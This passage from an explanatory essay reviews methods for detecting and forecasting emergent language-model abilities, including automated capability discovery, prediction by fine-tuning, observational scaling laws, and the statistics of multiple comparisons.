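B is positive if the model with the highest score is larger than the model with the lowest. Suppose six models, ordered from smallest to largest, score 10, 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60%. The range is 50 points and the square root of the median squared step is 10, so B is 5. If they score 10, 11, 10, 12, 11 and 60%, the range is still 50 points but the square root is 1, so B is 50.

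The measure is sensitive to noise in the flat part of the curve. If the typical step there were two points instead of one, B would fall from 50 to 25, even with the same jump at the end. The measure also depends on luck in training, as Zhao and colleagues found with their random starts.

In BIG-bench, scores rose gradually on tasks that mainly needed knowledge and suddenly on tasks with several steps or brittle scoring rules, so the scoring rule may have produced some of the sudden gains. *Training Trajectories of Language Models Across Scales* (2022) followed 74 of the tasks during training and picked out 12 that improved steadily and 6 that improved suddenly. On those 6, scores climbed steeply once the model's perplexity fell below 8. A perplexity of 8 means the model is about as uncertain of the next token as if it were choosing among eight equally likely ones.

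### Letting one model test another

Lu and colleagues replaced the human contributors with a language model, which they call the scientist. It writes tests for a second model, called the subject, which can be another copy of the same model. Their method, Automated Capability Discovery, repeats four steps.

1. The scientist reads a random sample from an archive of earlier tasks. At the start, the archive holds only trivial ones, such as repeating a greeting.

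2. It proposes a new family of tasks as a computer program, with instructions for the subject and a scoring method. It checks its own work for errors and adjusts the difficulty to how well the subject does.

3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it is "interestingly new".

4. The subject attempts the tasks several times, reasoning step by step. A program marks answers that can be checked exactly, and a language model judges the rest. The archive records a discovered capability if the subject succeeds consistently, and a failure if it fails consistently.

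With GPT-4o in both roles, 5,000 rounds produced 1,330 new task families in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming and legal interpretation. The run would have cost about $500 even if every rejected proposal had cost the full ten cents. About 20% of proposals were still new at the end.

Lu and colleagues then asked people to check the results. The raters considered 92.2% of the tasks clear and valid. If that rate holds for the whole archive, about 100 of the 1,330 tasks were faulty. The automatic marking had an F1 score of 0.86, which combines precision (the share of reported passes that were real) and recall (the share of real passes that were reported). False passes outnumbered false fails, so precision was below 0.86, and at least about one in seven reported passes was wrong in the raters' view. The marking and the raters agreed least on tasks that people rated very difficult, where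 a surprising ability would be most interesting.

Two examples that Lu and colleagues chose to print show how this can go wrong. They present the first as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. Asked to describe an object that looks from the side like a rectangle with a triangle on top, GPT-4o answered that it was a square pyramid 3 units high with a total height of 5, which doesn't account for the other 2 units. They present the second as a failure to follow simple instructions. GPT-4o had to reverse the words of a sentence, capitalise each one, and then replace "dog" with "cat", and it left "Dog" in place. But after the second step the sentence no longer contains "dog" in lower case, so a simple program that followed the instructions literally would have given the same answer.

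The choice of scientist also affects what the search finds. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 new families, many on stranger subjects such as languages for imaginary species. Lu and colleagues therefore suggest using several scientists. They recommend the method as an addition to existing tests.

Later systems try to make the search more reliable or cheaper. Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025), in *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 78 capabilities and write 8,529 problems, about 109 for each. That is enough to measure a score near 50% to within about nine points. They report strong agreement between human labels and the model's own checks of its answers. To save money, their system can test only some of the capabilities and estimate scores for the rest, each time testing the capability whose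 estimate is most uncertain. The estimates assume that similar capabilities have similar scores. This is usually reasonable, but an unexpected ability might be one where a model scores much higher than on similar capabilities, and the system could then miss it.

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *ProbeLLM*, search for failures and warn that an ambiguous question or a wrong reference answer can look like one. Their system uses only questions with checkable answers, and the model that writes them can search the web and run code to confirm each answer. It divides its effort between new topics and small variations on earlier questions. Within each search, it favours questions with a high value of

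p̂ + β √(log N / n)

where p̂ is the share of a question's variations that the subject got wrong, n is how often the system has varied that question, N is the same count for the question it came from, and β sets how much to favour neglected questions. A search for abilities could use the share of right answers instead. Either way, as with ExploreToM's stories, the resulting scores would not represent ordinary use.

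Automated search still has trouble with small samples. *Discovering Novel LLM Experts via Task-Capability Coevolution* (2026) extends the prompts of Lu and colleagues and specifies just two tasks in each family. A model that guesses each answer correctly half the time would pass both tasks in one family out of four.

### Fine-tuning weaker models to predict a jump

If developers could predict an ability, they could prepare a test for it before releasing the model. Prediction is hardest when every existing model scores at chance, because nobody can tell from those scores when they will start to rise. Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, used fine-tuning to get information from such models. As in Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' experiment, fine-tuning makes the rise begin in a weaker model, and with more practice examples it begins in a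 still weaker one. By measuring this shift for different numbers of examples, they could estimate where the rise would begin with almost none.

Their prediction for GSM8K, the set of mathematical word problems, shows how this works. They took saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter model, OpenLLaMA, from different points in its training. None scored above 3% with only solved examples in the prompt. Snell and colleagues fine-tuned each copy on different amounts of practice data and fitted the scores with

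score = A max(E(D) − L, 0) + B

E(D) = k (log D)^α + C

Here L is the copy's pre-training loss, D is the number of practice examples, and E(D) is the loss at which scores start to rise. A sets how steeply they rise and B is the score before the rise. The fit also determines k, α and C. Snell and colleagues then set D to the number of solved examples in an ordinary prompt and predicted that scores would start to rise at a loss of 2.006. When they checked the larger models, with 7 and 13 billion parameters, the rise began at 1.984. Loss falls during training, so the prediction was slightly early.

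They made the same prediction for three other tests. The task in CoLA is to judge whether a sentence is grammatically acceptable. The last column comes from further fits made without the most advanced copies.

| Test | Predicted loss | Actual loss | Published 90% interval | How far ahead, in training computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 2.006 | 1.984 | 1.813 to 2.003 | 3.9 times |
| MMLU | 1.855 | 1.814 | 1.825 to 1.869 | 4.3 times |
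| CommonsenseQA | 1.830 | 1.827 | 1.781 to 1.843 | 1.9 times |
| CoLA | 1.769 | 1.833 | 1.712 to 1.804 | 2.3 times |

All four predictions meet the researchers' standard for success, an error of no more than 0.1. That standard is generous, because a difference of 0.1 separates the Llama 2 models with 13 billion and 34 billion parameters in the figures Snell and colleagues use. Two of the four 90% intervals also exclude the actual value, although such intervals should rarely do so. On CoLA the jump came earlier than predicted, which is more worrying than a late jump if the ability is dangerous.

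The fits can also be fragile. When Snell and colleagues left out the last copy of the model, the error on CommonsenseQA rose from 0.003 to 0.985. They also applied the method to APPS, a programming test on which every Llama 2 model scored close to zero, and predicted that scores would begin to rise at about 325 billion parameters. They could not check this because the largest Llama 2 model has 70 billion.

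This method could not have predicted the rise from text-davinci-002 to text-davinci-003, which shared their pre-training. It also requires someone to name the ability and collect practice examples, so it can show when a suspected ability will arrive but cannot reveal one that nobody suspects.

### Fitting trends across public models

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, avoided training by using 77 public models from 21 families. They collected the models' scores on common tests and found that three summary numbers captured about 97% of the variation. The first, roughly a model's general ability, accounted for nearly 80% by itself. They then predicted the error rate on a new task with an S-shaped curve,

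error = h / (1 + exp(−(β·S + α)))

where S is the list of three summary numbers and h, β and α come from the fit. They fitted the curve to 47 weaker models and tried it on 30 stronger ones.

Four of the tasks were BIG-bench tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and multiplying two-digit numbers. With many models on the graph, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves. The summary numbers predicted the stronger models' scores much better than training computation did. Ruan and colleagues published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including one with 405 billion parameters. They report that the predictions held up. This is good evidence because they could not have fitted the curves to models that did not yet exist.

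But the weaker models had to score at least slightly above chance, so this is a forecast of how an ability will grow after its first signs. For the two arithmetic tasks, Ruan and colleagues had to exclude more of the stronger models from the fit because many were already close to perfect. They have even less evidence for their claim to have predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, which has to act over many steps. They held out only GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one test and only GPT-4 on the other.

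A tester could also use such a curve to look for unexpected results. If a new version's false-belief score is far above what its other scores predict, general improvement is a less likely explanation and the result is worth investigating.

In *How Predictable Are Large Language Model Capabilities?* (2023), Ye, Fu and colleagues trained a small network on 56,143 BIG-bench results. Its predictions explained over 95% of the variation in results it had not seen, and 94% on the emergent tasks. But the data often included the same model on the same task with a different number of solved examples. When the researchers held out whole model families and tasks together, the figure fell to 86%. They still consider it hard to predict a sudden jump from a description of the task alone.

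Zhao and colleagues' work on random starts raises another problem for all these forecasts. If some training runs learn a skill and others don't, a forecast needs both the chance that a run succeeds and the score of a successful run. Suppose 30% of runs would score 80% on a test and the rest would score 25%. The average is 41.5%, but no run would score close to that. Snell and colleagues took their saved copies from a single training run, so their intervals do not include the uncertainty from differences between runs.

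### The statistical price of a wide search

Suppose a tester compares two versions of a model on 200 tasks, using a test that gives a false alarm 5% of the time. Even if nothing has changed, about 200 × 0.05 = 10 tasks will seem to show a gain. A report that listed only those ten would look like evidence of ten new abilities. If the tester instead reran an archive of 1,330 automatically written tasks, they should expect about 67 false gains.

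Suppose that eight of the 200 abilities have really improved, and that the test detects a real gain 80% of the time. With a 5% threshold, it would flag about six of those eight, along with about ten of the 192 abilities that haven't improved. To screen out the false positives, the tester can test the flagged tasks again with new items, or require much stronger evidence the first time. The usual correction for 200 comparisons divides the 5% threshold by 200, which gives 0.025%.

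| Procedure | Real gains found, out of 8 | False alarms, out of 192 |
|---|---|---|
| One test at 5% | 6.4 | 9.6 |
| One test at 5%, then a fresh test of the 16 flagged tasks | 5.1 | 0.5 |
| One test at 0.025% | 1.3 | 0.05 |

After the first test alone, most of the apparent gains are false. The fresh test removes nearly all the false alarms and keeps most of the real gains. The stricter threshold removes even more false alarms but misses most of the real gains. The fresh test also takes fairly little work, because it needs new items for only 16 tasks.

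The tester should also use the fresh test to estimate the size of each gain. A task gets onto the list partly because random variation in the scores favoured the new version, so the first estimate is usually too high.

A fresh test protects against luck, but a model can still pass it by using a shortcut that works on the new items too. For example, text-davinci-003 would probably have scored just as high on twenty more stories of the kind Kosinski used in February 2023, since those stories had no true-belief controls to expose a shortcut. The new items therefore need controls that the first search lacked.
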